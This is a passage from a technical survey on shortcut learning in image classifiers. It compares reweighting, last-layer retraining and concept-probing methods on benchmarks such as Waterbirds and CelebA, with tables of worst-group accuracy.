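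weight = loss of shortcut network / (loss of shortcut network + loss of other network).

Suppose the shortcut network gives a red triangle a 0.99 probability of being a triangle, and the other network gives it 0.7. The losses are 0.01 and 0.36, and the weight is 0.03. For a blue triangle with probabilities of 0.05 and 0.5, the losses are 3.0 and 0.69, and the weight is 0.81, about 30 times that of the red triangle.

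On CelebA, accuracy on images that conflict with the shortcut rose from 52.5% to 81.2%, close to the 83.4% that Group DRO reached using group labels. Average accuracy across groups rose from 70.3% to 84.2%. When ordinary cross-entropy replaced the special loss, the shortcut network also learned some of the target, and the method did no better than standard training on the coloured digits.

Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021), in *Just Train Twice*, use a simpler procedure:

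1. Train a network in the standard way for a limited number of epochs.
2. Collect the training images it misclassifies, called the error set.
3. Train a new network on all the images, with each image in the error set repeated λ times.

If the first network is a pure red detector, the error set is exactly the 20 counterexamples, and λ = 49 makes all four groups equal. The number of epochs matters because a network that trains for too long makes no errors. On Waterbirds, 40 to 60 epochs worked well.

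Liu and colleagues compared the methods after tuning each for worst-group accuracy:

| Method | Waterbirds, average | Waterbirds, worst group | CelebA, average | CelebA, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 97.3% | 72.6% | 95.6% | 47.2% |
| Learning from Failure | 91.2% | 78.0% | 85.1% | 77.2% |
| Just Train Twice | 93.3% | 86.7% | 88.0% | 81.1% |
| Group DRO (group labels) | 93.5% | 91.4% | 92.9% | 88.9% |

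More than half of the error set on Waterbirds consisted of waterbirds on water, which belong to a majority group. The counterexamples were landbirds on water, at 27% of the set, and waterbirds on land, at 19%, even though the set included 87.5% of the waterbirds on land. On CelebA, about three-quarters of the error set were blond women. The first network evidently made many errors on the rarer class as well as on the counterexamples.

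Just Train Twice works partly by balancing the classes. When Liu and colleagues removed the waterbirds on water from the error set, worst-group accuracy fell from 86.7% to 80.7%. When they replaced every image in the set with another from the same group, it fell only to 86.0%, so the mix of groups mattered more than the particular images. In the comparison by Idrissi and colleagues, Just Train Twice scored 85.6% on Waterbirds and 75.6% on CelebA, no better than upsampling the classes.

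### A blur test after training

In *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence*, Kumar (2026) looks for counterexamples after the first network has finished training, so there is no need to stop it at the right moment. By then the network classifies nearly every image correctly, and its errors no longer reveal the counterexamples. Kumar argues that the network has memorised them one by one and that memorised answers are fragile. The test therefore blurs each training image and flags it if the network's answer changes.

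| Waterbirds group | Flagged | Accuracy, standard | Accuracy, blur test | Accuracy, true group labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 7.3% | 99.7% | 97.8% | 96.8% |
| Landbird on water | 70.7% | 77.8% | 81.0% | 89.7% |
| Waterbird on land | 69.6% | 57.3% | 80.8% | 85.8% |
| Waterbird on water | 3.5% | 93.6% | 93.5% | 91.9% |

Kumar then split each class into flagged and unflagged images and trained a new network, sampling equally from the four resulting sets. Worst-group accuracy rose from 57.3% to 80.8%, compared with 85.8% when using the true groups.

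Landbirds on water gained much less than waterbirds on land, at least partly because of the false alarms. Of the 462 flagged images, 293 belong to majority groups, and most of these are landbirds on land. Landbirds on water therefore received only about 9% of the draws, compared with 25% under the true labels.

The result comes from one run on one dataset, and Kumar did not vary the amount of blur. Blur also suits Waterbirds because it removes the fine detail of the bird but preserves the broad colours of the background, so the classifier is likely to change its answer on an image whose background is typical of the wrong class. If the correlated concept were a fine texture, blurring would remove the shortcut instead, and the test might flag the wrong images.

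### Mislabelled images

A network that makes errors on counterexamples also makes them on mislabelled images. Suppose that 10% of the labels in the triangle example are flipped at random. A red detector's predictions then differ from the labels on 98 majority images and 18 counterexamples. The two mislabelled counterexamples are not among its errors, because their wrong labels match their colours. The error set has 116 images, and 84% of them are mislabelled. If Just Train Twice repeated each of them 49 times, a perfect triangle detector would be counted wrong on 73% of the resulting training set.

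The blur test probably has the same weakness, since a network has to memorise mislabelled images too.

Jo, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise*, measured the damage from wrong labels by flipping training labels. With 10% of the labels wrong, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds fell from 88.3% to 58.7% for AFR, which gives more weight to images with a high loss, and from 90.6% to 72.9% for group DRO. Group DRO does not have to find the counterexamples, but it still increases the weight of whichever group has the highest loss, and wrong labels raise the loss.

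Their own method, published in October 2026, ignores the loss when it sets the weights. It compares the training images with a small reference set of correctly labelled validation images, taken mainly from the minority groups. Optimal transport is the cheapest way to move weight from one set of points to another, where the cost depends on the distance moved. The method has three steps:

1. Use a pretrained network to turn every image into a list of features, and measure the distances between training images and reference images with the same label.
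2. Solve the transport problem, which gives each training image a number f. This number shows how much the total cost would rise if the image had slightly more weight.
3. Give each image a weight proportional to e^(−f/τ), where τ controls how unequal the weights are.

If f differs by 2τ between two images, their weights differ by a factor of e², or 7.4. On Waterbirds, the average weight was 10.19 for waterbirds on land, 6.32 for landbirds on water, and 0.31 for landbirds on land, on a scale where equal weighting gives 1. A landbird on land mislabeled "waterbird" is compared with real waterbirds on land. It shares their background but otherwise looks different, so it should get a low weight if the pretrained features capture the bird and not just the forest behind it.

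The table shows worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds. The middle method corrects labels by comparing each image with its nearest neighbours.

| Labels flipped | Group DRO | Nearest-neighbour correction | Optimal-transport weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 90.6% | 91.0% | 90.9% |
| 10% | 72.9% | 82.4% | 89.4% |
| 20% | 54.3% | 74.7% | 87.9% |
| 30% | 52.2% | 68.9% | 85.3% |

On CelebA with 30% of labels flipped, the three methods scored 54.8%, 70.2% and 78.2%. When the errors were concentrated in the minority groups, with 60% of the labels in those groups wrong, the nearest-neighbour method scored 7.5% on Waterbirds, while the optimal-transport weights scored 78.3%. The nearest-neighbour method did badly because most neighbours of a mislabelled counterexample were also mislabelled.

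In theory, the effect of these weights also fades if a network trains until it fits all its training data. The trials show only that the weights worked for the training lengths used.

### Selecting a small training subset

Developers also discard images to save computing time, without considering shortcuts. *The Impact of Coreset Selection on Spurious Correlations and Group Robustness* (Dharmasiri, Yang and colleagues, July 2025) examines whether this reduces or worsens the bias, using ten datasets of images and text, five ways of scoring images and several rules for choosing among the scores.

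They measure bias by how much more common the correlated concept is in one class than in the whole dataset:

bias level = largest value of (share of class with the concept / share of all images with the concept).

A value of 1 means no correlation. For the triangles it is 0.98/0.5 = 1.96. For Waterbirds it is 3.7, because 95% of the waterbirds but only 26% of all the birds are on water.

The effect depends on the score. Some scores come from a network trained on the task, such as the distance between its predicted probabilities and the true label. Two of the three scores of this kind identified counterexamples much better than chance on all five datasets in the main comparison, so keeping the easiest images by such a score tends to discard counterexamples, while keeping the hardest tends to retain them. Other scores measure how far an image lies from the centre of a cluster in a pretrained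 network's features. These were close to chance at identifying counterexamples on the three more realistic datasets, so selecting by them is less likely to change the bias in either direction.

A less biased subset did not reliably produce a better classifier. Some 10% subsets of Waterbirds produced classifiers with similar average accuracy but very different worst-group accuracy. As randomly selected subsets became smaller, average accuracy stayed high but worst-group accuracy fell substantially. A random tenth of Waterbirds contains only five or six waterbirds on land, while subsampling to equal group sizes keeps all 56 of them in an even smaller set.

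### The cost in average accuracy

Nearly every remedy lowers average accuracy, because the correlated concept helps classify images like those in the training set. In the tuned comparison by Sagawa and colleagues, average accuracy on Waterbirds was 97.0% for standard training, 95.1% for upsampling groups and 93.5% for Group DRO. On CelebA, both remedies lowered it from 94.9% to 92.9%. Training with the optimal-transport weights gave average accuracies of 92.7% on Waterbirds and 91.2% on CelebA.

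Kumar reports that overall accuracy rises from 85.8% to 88.9% on the balanced test set. But when the groups are weighted by their shares of the training set, as in the other papers, accuracy falls from 97.0% to 96.0%.

Just Train Twice lowered average accuracy much more on CelebA, by 7.6 points. That is about 76 more errors per 1,000 portraits like those in the training set. Only about nine of the 1,000 would show blond men, and the method would classify about three more of these correctly. Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends on where the classifier will be used and how serious it is to consistently misclassify one group. This average matters little to a developer who expects the correlation to disappear.

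### Whether group labels are really unnecessary

Several of these methods don't need group labels for the training images, but most still used group labels to choose settings such as the number of epochs, the regularisation strength and λ.

| Method | Use of group labels |
|---|---|
| Group DRO, balancing groups | All training images, and validation images to choose settings |
| Balancing classes (Idrissi and colleagues) | Validation images, to choose settings |
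| Learning from Failure, Just Train Twice (as tested by Liu and colleagues) | Validation images, to choose settings |
| Optimal-transport weights | Validation images, to calculate the weights |
| Balancing classes (LaBonte and colleagues) | Not needed to choose the class ratio |
| Blur test | None reported, except to measure the results |

When Liu and colleagues chose settings by average validation accuracy instead of using group labels, the worst-group accuracy of Just Train Twice fell from 86.7% to 62.5% on Waterbirds and from 81.1% to 40.6% on CelebA. That of Learning from Failure fell to 44.1% and 24.4%. Both methods then did worse on both datasets than standard training tuned with group labels. Choosing by average accuracy favoured weaker regularisation and longer training, the conditions under which weights are least effective.

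Idrissi and colleagues made the same comparison for seven methods. The table shows worst-group accuracy averaged over their four datasets.

| Method | Settings chosen with group labels | Settings chosen by average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 73.5% | 57.9% |
| Just Train Twice | 74.1% | 54.4% |
| Upsampling classes | 76.2% | 63.1% |
| Subsampling classes | 69.6% | 45.2% |
| Upsampling groups | 78.4% | 61.2% |
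| Subsampling groups | 78.8% | 68.4% |
| Group DRO | 80.5% | 65.6% |

Standard training with group labels for validation did better than Group DRO with group labels for training only. A developer who can annotate only some images would do better to start with the validation set.

Group labels may have partial substitutes. LaBonte and colleagues chose among their balancing methods by worst-class accuracy, which requires only class labels, and arrived at the same choices as with worst-group accuracy on both photograph datasets. However, they took most of their other settings from earlier papers, including one by Idrissi and colleagues, who had tuned with group labels. The blur test comes closest to needing no group labels, but the evidence for it is a single run on a dataset whose shortcut was already known.

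The number of labels can be small. Just Train Twice still reached 86.9% on Waterbirds with a tenth of the validation set, 119 images, but only 76.0% with a twentieth. On CelebA, a twentieth of the validation set, 993 images, was enough. Someone still has to know which concept to annotate, and at first nobody knew to annotate the chest drains on X-rays.

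## What the network still represents, and retraining only its last layer

A classifier that labels a blue triangle "not a triangle" may have no usable information about shape, or it may represent shape well but give colour too much weight in its last layer. In the first case, a developer has to train a better network. In the second, refitting that linear layer is enough and takes minutes.

### Concepts as directions

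A linear probe multiplies each number that a layer produces by a weight and adds up the results to predict whether a concept is present. The weights form a vector, and this vector gives the direction in which the layer's activity shifts when the concept appears. Researchers call it a concept activation vector. To find the vector for "red", they collect images that contain red and a random set of other images, record the layer's activity a for each, and fit a linear classifier so that

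a · v + b > 0 for images with the concept, and a · v + b ≤ 0 for the others,

where v is the concept vector and b is a constant.

TCAV (testing with concept activation vectors) uses v to check whether a class score depends on the concept. It computes the share of the class's images for which the score rises when the activity moves a tiny distance along v. Unlike a probe's accuracy, this share also depends on what the rest of the network does with the activity. But it is only informative if v points towards the named concept and nothing else.

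Suppose one number in a layer represents shape, another represents colour, and the score for "triangle" is three times the shape number. Colour then has no effect on the answer. If the vector for red has components of 0.2 for shape and 0.98 for colour, a step along it still raises the triangle score by 0.6 times the length of the step. This happens for every image, so the TCAV score for red is 100%.

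### Red and triangle in the Elements dataset

In *Explaining Explainability*, Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024) produced this confusion deliberately. Each image in their synthetic dataset, Elements, contains several objects that vary in colour, shape, texture, size, brightness and position. They trained networks on three versions of the dataset that differed only in how the concepts "red" and "triangle" were related, and measured the cosine similarity of the two concept vectors (1 for the same direction, 0 for a right angle, −1 for opposite directions).

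| Version | Relation in the images | Similarity of the "red" and "triangle" vectors |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Every combination equally likely | No positive association |
| 2 | Only triangles are ever red | Small and positive |
| 3 | Red and triangle always occur together | Almost as high as a concept's similarity to itself |

Concepts that exclude each other often had negative similarity. The vector for red therefore also stood for "not blue" and "not green".

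One of the classes was "striped triangle", which depends only on texture and shape. In the first version, only stripes and triangle had high TCAV scores across several layers, but in the second, red also had a high score. Yet the network recognised all 2,374 striped triangles in the test set, so Nicolson and colleagues conclude that it probably did not use red and that the overlap between the vectors had inflated the score.

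That conclusion is reasonable but not certain. The perfect result shows that the network can recognise a striped triangle without red. It could still use red as extra evidence, because every red object in this version is a triangle. Testing it on striped red squares would show whether it does.

The same overlap occurs in photographs. In CelebA, "beard" and "necktie" have similar vectors because both are common in pictures of men. *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement* (Erogullari, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2025) adds a penalty that pushes the vectors towards right angles. After 300 rounds of optimisation, the vectors were almost exactly at right angles and distinguished images with and without each concept nearly as well as before. Separating the vectors makes it easier to add or remove one concept at a time, but does not by itself show which concept the classifier uses.

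### Dividing up a layer's variance

Rane, Simnacher and colleagues (2026), in *ICON decomposition*, published in August 2026, argue that the trouble comes from testing concepts one at a time. A probe for red can succeed because red accompanies triangles in the images used for the audit, whatever the network has learned. Their method instead estimates how much of a layer's variation each concept explains, given all the other concepts and the label:

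1. Combine the concepts and the label into components that are at right angles to one another and that capture as much as possible of what the layer represents.
2. Calculate the share of the layer's variance that each component explains.
3. Divide each share among the original concepts. Where concepts overlap, the strongest contributor receives the shared part.
4. Report whatever remains as unexplained.

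A large remainder may mean that the network is using something not on the list, or that it encodes a listed concept in a way that a linear method misses.

Rane and colleagues tested ICON on simulated brain images, where they could measure each concept's true importance by changing the concept and observing the effect on each layer. Only 15 of the 100 available concepts affected the network. In the next-to-last layer, ICON's error was 0.22, compared with 0.39 for the best of seven other methods. An error of 0.22 means that 22% of the total importance was assigned to the wrong concepts, so ICON is still far from exact. At the final output, a standard regression measure was slightly more accurate, with an error of 0.14 compared with ICON's 0.15.

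The skin-cancer experiment is closer to the problem of red triangles. Rane and colleagues inserted the outline of a microscope lens into some melanoma images. They then audited a network trained without the lens, so the lens's correct importance was zero. Across image sets in which the correlation between lens and melanoma rose from 0.30 to 0.94, ICON estimated the lens's importance at less than 1% in the last two layers, while the linear probe estimated it at up to 12%. In other networks, as the share of melanoma training images with the lens rose from 0% to 90%, ICON's estimate for the final output rose from about 0% to 43%.

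Early layers represented the lens in both kinds of network because it was visible in the images. The clean network filtered it out by the last few layers, but a network trained with the lens in 40% of melanoma images kept it through to the output. Tracking a concept across layers is therefore more informative than finding it in a single layer.

Assigning the shared variance to the strongest contributor is a convention, though, and it could understate a weaker concept that the network uses. When two concepts always agree in the audit images, no method of dividing the variance can separate them.

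### Deep Feature Reweighting

We can also test whether a network has learned the target by fitting a new last layer as a linear probe for the target, using images in which the correlation is broken. The images need to be balanced because a "triangle" probe fitted to the original 1,000 images could succeed by using colour. If the probe works, it can also replace the old last layer as a remedy for the shortcut.

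Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, call this Deep Feature Reweighting (DFR). The procedure is as follows:

1. Train a network in the standard way on all the training images.
2. Discard its last layer and freeze the rest.
3. Take a separate set of images with group labels and subsample it to equal groups.
4. Run these images through the frozen network and record the features. A ResNet-50 produces 2,048 numbers per image.
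5. Fit a logistic regression (a linear classifier trained with cross-entropy) to the features, with a penalty on the absolute size of the weights. This penalty sets many weights to exactly zero.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 with ten random selections and average the weights.

On Waterbirds, the smallest validation group has 133 images, so each selection has 532. A linear classifier with 2,048 features could easily fit that few images by chance patterns, so the penalty is needed. The penalty's strength is the only setting to tune.

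### Evidence that the target is still there

Kirichenko and colleagues first trained networks on versions of Waterbirds with different correlations. They then tested the networks on ordinary images and on birds cut out and placed on a plain grey background. The table shows worst-group accuracy.

| Training images | Test with backgrounds | Test on grey |
|---|---|---|
| Background matches the bird in 50% | 91.9% | 94.7% |
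| Background matches in 95% | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| Background matches in 100% | 38.4% | 94% |
| Birds on grey only | 75.2% | 95.5% |

The network trained without counterexamples failed badly when the backgrounds were misleading, but it recognised birds on grey backgrounds about as well as the other networks did. Its class scores were close to the sum of a score for the background and a score for the bird. A misleading background can therefore outweigh a bird that the network has recognised, much as colour outweighs a blurred outline in the log-odds calculation.

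All these networks had been pretrained on ImageNet, however, and may have known about birds from the start. A stricter test used stacked images like those of Shah and colleagues, with the upper digit as the shortcut and a harder picture below as the target. The first version of the paper by Kirichenko and colleagues gives the worst-group accuracy of a new linear classifier fitted to the features of a ResNet-20:

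| Target in the lower half | Shortcut matches in 95% | 99% | 100% | Trained without the shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits 7 and 9 | 99% | 99% | 99% | 100% |
| Coats and dresses | 95% | 94% | 90% | 97% |
| Cars and trucks | 90% | 81% | 62% | 90% |

With a perfect correlation, the original networks scored 0% in the worst group on all three tasks. They still represented most of the information about the target for the digits and the clothing. For the cars and trucks, much of that information was missing, and no new last layer could have recovered it. The answer to the opening question therefore depends on the data. The network represents the target well if there are a few counterexamples or if the target is not too much harder than the shortcut.

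High accuracy here does not prove that training put the information into the features, since Hermann and Lampinen could decode colour perfectly from an untrained network. Kirichenko and colleagues compared their results with another baseline and concluded that the networks had learned real information about the target, especially at 95% and 99%.

### Retraining as a remedy

The next table shows test accuracy with a pretrained ResNet-50. In the last two rows, the training data contained no landbirds on water, waterbirds on land or blond men until the last layer was retrained.

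| Network and last layer | Waterbirds, worst group | Waterbirds, average | CelebA, worst group | CelebA, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 74.9% | 98.1% | 46.9% | 95.3% |
| Retrained on validation images | 92.9% | 94.2% | 88.3% | 91.3% |
| Retrained on images already used in training | 90.2% | 97.0% | 80.7% | 90.6% |
| Standard training, no counterexamples | 31.9% | 96.0% | 21.7% | 95.2% |
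| The same, retrained on balanced images | 89.9% | 94.3% | 89.0% | 91.6% |

Retraining the last layer on validation images (DFR) did about as well as Group DRO, with far fewer group labels. The comparison is slightly uneven, because DFR learns from the labelled validation images, while most other methods use them only to choose settings. Kirichenko and colleagues reply that anyone who has such labels should learn from them.

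Retraining the last layer on images already used to train the network worked less well, particularly on CelebA. By the end of training, the network had adapted to its few counterexamples individually, so the last layer was fitted to features that no longer resembled those of new images from the same groups. On CelebA, it was better to leave blond men out of the first stage and use them only to retrain the last layer.

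Retraining the last layer had less effect on a preference for texture over shape. When shape and texture conflicted, an ImageNet network classified 21.4% of images by shape. Retraining its last layer on pictures with their texture removed raised this to 34.0%, while training a whole network on those pictures raised it to 81.4%. The original network evidently represented some shape information that it didn't use, but most of the gain from training a whole network came from different features. Retraining the last layer also lowered accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs from 76.0% to 65.1%.

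Some information may also be lost before the last layer. Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2024), in *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations*, therefore fit the new classifier to features selected from every layer and report significant gains in worst-group accuracy on several standard benchmarks.

### What determines the quality of the features

If standard training already learns the target, methods such as Group DRO might work because they train a better last layer. Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues tested this in *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (2022) by applying DFR to networks trained in different ways. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy was 68.8% with standard training and 90.6% with Group DRO. After DFR retrained the last layer of both networks, the figures were 91.1% and 90%. Across six image and text datasets, no method that balanced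 groups or classes improved on standard training by more than 1–2% after DFR. DFR did not improve the best Group DRO networks, apparently because their last layers were already close to optimal.

Early stopping and strong weight decay also worked mainly by changing the last layer. On CelebA, networks trained without weight decay had the lowest worst-group accuracy before retraining and the highest after it. This helps explain why group weights lose their effect in long training. The last layer gradually returns to relying on the shortcut, while the features keep the information about the target.

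The choice of network and its pretraining mattered much more. Izmailov and colleagues trained 78 networks on each of two datasets, Waterbirds and CelebA. Those with higher average accuracy on data like the training set also had higher worst-group accuracy after retraining. The best, versions of ConvNeXt pretrained on a larger ImageNet collection, reached 97.2% on Waterbirds and 92.2% on CelebA.

The Waterbirds score of 97.2% warrants some caution. Some landbird species are mislabelled as waterbirds, so a classifier that identified every bird correctly would score only about 93% on the waterbird class. The higher score suggests that the new last layer had learned which landbird species carry the wrong label.

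Waterbirds is also a poor test of what a network learns despite a correlation. A ResNet-50 never trained on Waterbirds reached 88.2% with a new last layer, compared with 92.9% after training on it. Training raised one pretrained ConvNeXt only from 94% to 94.3%, and its pretraining classes had included many of the same species. On the other three image datasets, training consistently improved the features.

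DFR often failed to improve networks on one of those datasets, the collection of X-rays in which many collapsed lungs appear with a chest drain. Izmailov and colleagues suggest that those networks already weighted their features well. If so, the lower accuracy on patients without drains must come from the features themselves or from harder images, and better weights would not fix it.

### Automatic Feature Reweighting

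DFR needs group labels for the images used in retraining. Qiu, Potapczynski and colleagues (2023), in *Simple and Fast Group Robustness by Automatic Feature Reweighting*, remove this requirement by inferring the weights from the network's errors. They train a network on 80% of the training images until it fits them, then retrain its last layer on the other 20% with the weights

weight ∝ e^(−γp) / (number of retraining images in the class),

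where p is the probability that the first network gave to the correct label and γ controls how strongly errors count. A second penalty keeps the new last layer close to the old one.

Suppose the first network in Automatic Feature Reweighting (AFR) gives a red triangle a 0.95 probability of being a triangle and a blue one 0.1. With γ = 4.4, the blue triangle's weight is e^(4.4 × 0.85) ≈ 42 times the red one's. Unlike Just Train Twice, AFR does not have to stop training its first network early, because even a fully trained network makes errors on counterexamples it has not seen.

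On Waterbirds, γ = 4.4 gave each of the four groups between 15% and 31% of the total weight, although their shares of the training images range from 1% to 73%. Worst-group accuracy was 90.4%, close to DFR's 92.9%. On CelebA it was 82.0%, compared with 88.3% for DFR. Blond women were the second-worst group and outnumbered blond men about 14 to 1, so they received most of the extra weight. With weights based on the true groups, the same retraining reached 86%.

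A better formula would not have closed this gap. Qiu and colleagues trained a small network to find the most balanced weights it could from the first network's predictions and the class labels, but those weights did not balance the groups on CelebA either. Jo and colleagues found that AFR also does badly when labels are wrong.

### Why unbalanced images seemed to help

*Towards Last-layer Retraining for Group Robustness with Fewer Annotations* (LaBonte, Muthukumar and Kumar, 2023) trained a network on a random 95% of the data and retrained its last layer on the other 5%, balancing only the classes in both stages. This raised worst-group accuracy by up to 17% over class-balanced training on all the data, with no group labels and no extra data. The gain was surprising because counterexamples were just as scarce in the held-out 5%, and the paper left the reason open.

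In December 2025, two of the same researchers returned to the question with others in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (Hill, LaBonte and colleagues, 2025). The paper starts from neural collapse, a tendency for the features of a class's images to shrink towards the class average during long training. Majority groups dominate that average, so a last layer trained on collapsed features would favour them. The features of images the network has not seen do not collapse, so retraining on those images might lead to the max-margin boundary for more varied features, which under some conditions treats the groups more fairly.

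The hypothesis failed at each step that they checked:

- **Collapse.** They measured the scatter of features within classes relative to the distance between classes, which should approach zero. It fell in the first few epochs and then stayed roughly constant, even after more than three times the usual training. The values for training and held-out images were of similar size.
- **Margins.** A group's smallest margin on the held-out images said little about its test accuracy. The correlations were 0.27–0.29 on Waterbirds and 0.46–0.53 on CelebA.
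- **Convergence.** After ten times the usual number of steps, the new last layer had still not reached the max-margin solution. The very slow, logarithmic progress predicted for linear classifiers would explain this.

Hill and colleagues then tested a simpler explanation, that retraining helps when its images are better balanced than those used in the first stage. They varied the ratio of minority to majority images from 0.05 to 1 separately in each stage, keeping the classes equal in size and the amount of data fixed. To make the comparison fair, they also included the images set aside for retraining in standard training.

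Retraining gave a significant gain only when its data had a higher ratio than the original training data, and it did harm when the ratio was lower. A network retrained at a given ratio ended up with about the same worst-group accuracy as one trained at that ratio from the start. The worst-group accuracies of the two procedures had an average correlation of 0.93 on Waterbirds, more than 0.99 on a dataset of online comments, and about 0.74 on CelebA, where individual values ranged from 0.35 to 0.93. Individual coefficients are unreliable because each compares only five ratios, and two accuracies that both improve with balance would correlate anyway. The harm from retraining on less balanced data is more convincing evidence than these correlations.

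On the benchmarks in their usual proportions, retraining the last layer without any balancing was no better than standard training on all the data. The setup of the 2023 experiments largely explains the earlier gains. On CelebA, they balanced classes by upsampling in both stages. Upsampling damages a whole network in long training, so the baseline was weak. It does not do the same damage to a linear layer on fixed features, so retraining could recover what the first stage had lost. On Waterbirds, the main comparison used half of the validation set, which has balanced backgrounds, for retraining.

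AFR fits the same explanation because its weights effectively make the retraining images more balanced. With γ = 0, AFR reduces to retraining with class weights, the setting for which Stromberg and colleagues derived their correction.

Class-balanced retraining is still useful. With little computation, it brought a CelebA network trained with badly chosen class weights back to the level of the best class-balanced network. In a few combinations it even outperformed every network trained in one stage by at least one standard deviation, so group balance may not fully explain why retraining helps. But its benefit depends on how far balancing the classes also balances the groups. Hill and colleagues expect DFR, which uses true group labels, to remain the approximate upper limit for retraining methods that don't use them.

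They also point out that no theory yet adequately explains why standard training learns the target alongside the shortcut, as all these methods assume it does. The parity analysis by Qiu, Kuang and Goel partly explains this, since errors on counterexamples keep providing a training signal for the target. But it cannot explain why the networks trained without any counterexamples still represented digits and clothing well.

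## Tests with few counterexamples or several shortcuts

Waterbirds and CelebA are fairly easy benchmarks. Each is normally used to study one known shortcut, and the Waterbirds validation set has an unusually large share of counterexamples. A developer with 1,000 images and 20 counterexamples has much less data than these benchmarks provide.

Independent comparisons have often been less favourable to the remedies than the papers that proposed them. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, cite several comparisons with mixed results, including *Change is Hard* by Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023). They note that standard training sometimes matched or outperformed the remedies. Their own comparison uses the same group sizes as the triangle example.

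### Eight counterexamples per group

The simplest dataset in the comparison, Squares, consists of small images of a red square on a plain background. The target concept is whether the square is dark or bright, and the correlated concept is whether the background is dark or bright. In 98% of the images, the square is dark and the background bright, or the reverse. Of the 1,000 images, 800 are for training and 200 for validation, so each minority group (dark on dark and bright on bright) has 8 training images and only 2 validation images. The test set has 400 images from each group.

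Delzer and Bender trained a ResNet-18 from random weights. It correctly classified every training image, including the counterexamples, but only 1.8% of the test images in the worst group. When they plotted its predictions for all combinations of the two brightness values, the boundary between the classes depended almost entirely on the background.

They then tried to correct this network with five remedies, including Group DRO and last-layer retraining. Two others use a concept vector for the correlated concept. One removes that direction from a layer's activity, and the other penalises the network when its class scores change along it. The fifth, counterfactual knowledge distillation, creates new counterexamples:

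1. A generative model alters each image slightly until the network changes its answer.
2. A teacher, who would normally be a human expert, judges whether the altered image really belongs to the other class.
3. If it does not, the image keeps its original label and joins the training set.
4. The network's last layer is retrained on the enlarged set.

If the network detects red, the easiest way to change its prediction for a red triangle is to recolor the triangle blue. The teacher still labels it a triangle, so the training set gains a correctly labeled blue triangle.

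The table shows worst-group accuracy for all the datasets in the study. In the versions with one small group, one class is split evenly between the two values of the correlated concept, and only the other class has a rare combination.

| Dataset (correlated concept) | Small groups | Uncorrected | Last-layer retraining | Group DRO | Concept penalty | Counterfactual distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
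| Squares | 2 | 1.8% | 4.8% | 50.3% | 53.6% | 88.3% |
| Squares | 1 | 12.0% | 50.0% | 58.8% | 81.0% | 78.0% |
| Smiling (watermark) | 2 | 7.3% | 34.1% | 4.8% | 32.6% | 51.2% |
| Smiling (watermark) | 1 | 1.0% | 1.5% | 42.7% | 65.4% | 84.4% |
| Blond hair (gender) | 2 | 38.2% | 35.8% | 39.4% | 55.8% | 52.1% |
| Blond hair (gender) | 1 | 40.6% | 41.8% | 43.0% | 66.1% | 67.9% |
| Tumour tissue (hospital's colour cast) | 2 | 9.2% | 23.0% | 53.9% | 68.7% | 45.9% |
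| Tumour tissue (hospital's colour cast) | 1 | 42.1% | 60.5% | 75.6% | 54.9% | 36.2% |
| Follicles (size) | – | 48.1% | 70.8% | 66.7% | 66.7% | 66.7% |
| Mean | | 22.3% | 35.8% | 48.4% | 60.5% | 63.4% |

Group DRO's worst-group accuracy of 50.3% on the first version of Squares is barely better than random guessing, which would score 50% in every group. Its average across the four groups was 61.3%, so its accuracy in the two majority groups averaged at most about 72%, whereas the uncorrected network had classified nearly all of those images correctly. Counterfactual distillation reached an average of 94.5%, so it did teach the network to use the square.

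On one version of the tumour images, however, counterfactual distillation lowered worst-group accuracy from 42.1% to 36.2%. Delzer and Bender could not find out why, because judging whether an altered tissue image is realistic takes expert knowledge.

### Why last-layer retraining did so little

On the version of Squares with two small groups, retraining the last layer raised worst-group accuracy by only three percentage points, although the same idea had worked well on Waterbirds. The balanced set had 32 images, eight from each group, all taken from the original training data. The network already classified them correctly, so their loss was close to zero and produced almost no gradient for updating the last layer.

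The Follicles dataset has more counterexamples. It contains 1,507 microscope images of ovarian follicles, which the classifier must sort into an early and a growing stage. The number of cell layers determines the stage, but growing follicles also tend to be larger. This correlation between size and stage arose naturally and is weaker, with a coefficient of about 0.62. The smallest group had 93 training images, so the balanced set had 372, with 93 from each of the four groups. Before retraining, the network classified only 81.6% of these correctly, which left room for improvement. Retraining raised worst-group accuracy from 48.1% to 70.8%.

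The 70.8% was the best worst-group result on Follicles, but its lead over 66.7% is small. The smallest group has 117 images, and training used 93 of them. At most 24 remain for testing, so a single image could account for the difference.

The comparison put both older remedies at a disadvantage. Last-layer retraining works better on images that the network has not seen, but Delzer and Bender reused training images because holding some back would have weakened the network that all the remedies started from. They also left out the usual penalty on the weights. They applied Group DRO to a network that had already learned the shortcut, whereas developers normally use it from the start of training.

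The winning method, counterfactual distillation, had advantages too. Bender was the lead author of the 2023 paper that introduced it, and both authors worked on a later paper about it. They replaced the human expert with a network trained on a version of the data with equal groups. The method therefore needed no group labels, but this network had learned from the images that the other remedies lacked. A human expert could supply the same knowledge, but would have to check several thousand altered images.

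### Choosing settings with two validation images

If a minority group has two validation images, its measured accuracy can only be 0%, 50% or 100%. A classifier that is right half the time in each of two such groups has a 1 in 16 chance of getting all four images right. Among 100 such classifiers with independent errors, about six would appear perfect on these groups.

This mattered most for the remedies with many settings. For the penalty on the concept vector, Delzer and Bender had to choose a layer, a way of computing the vector and a penalty strength, among other settings. Small changes to these could alter the results drastically, and validation accuracy often predicted test accuracy poorly. Group DRO and last-layer retraining had fewer settings, so their results depended less on a lucky choice.

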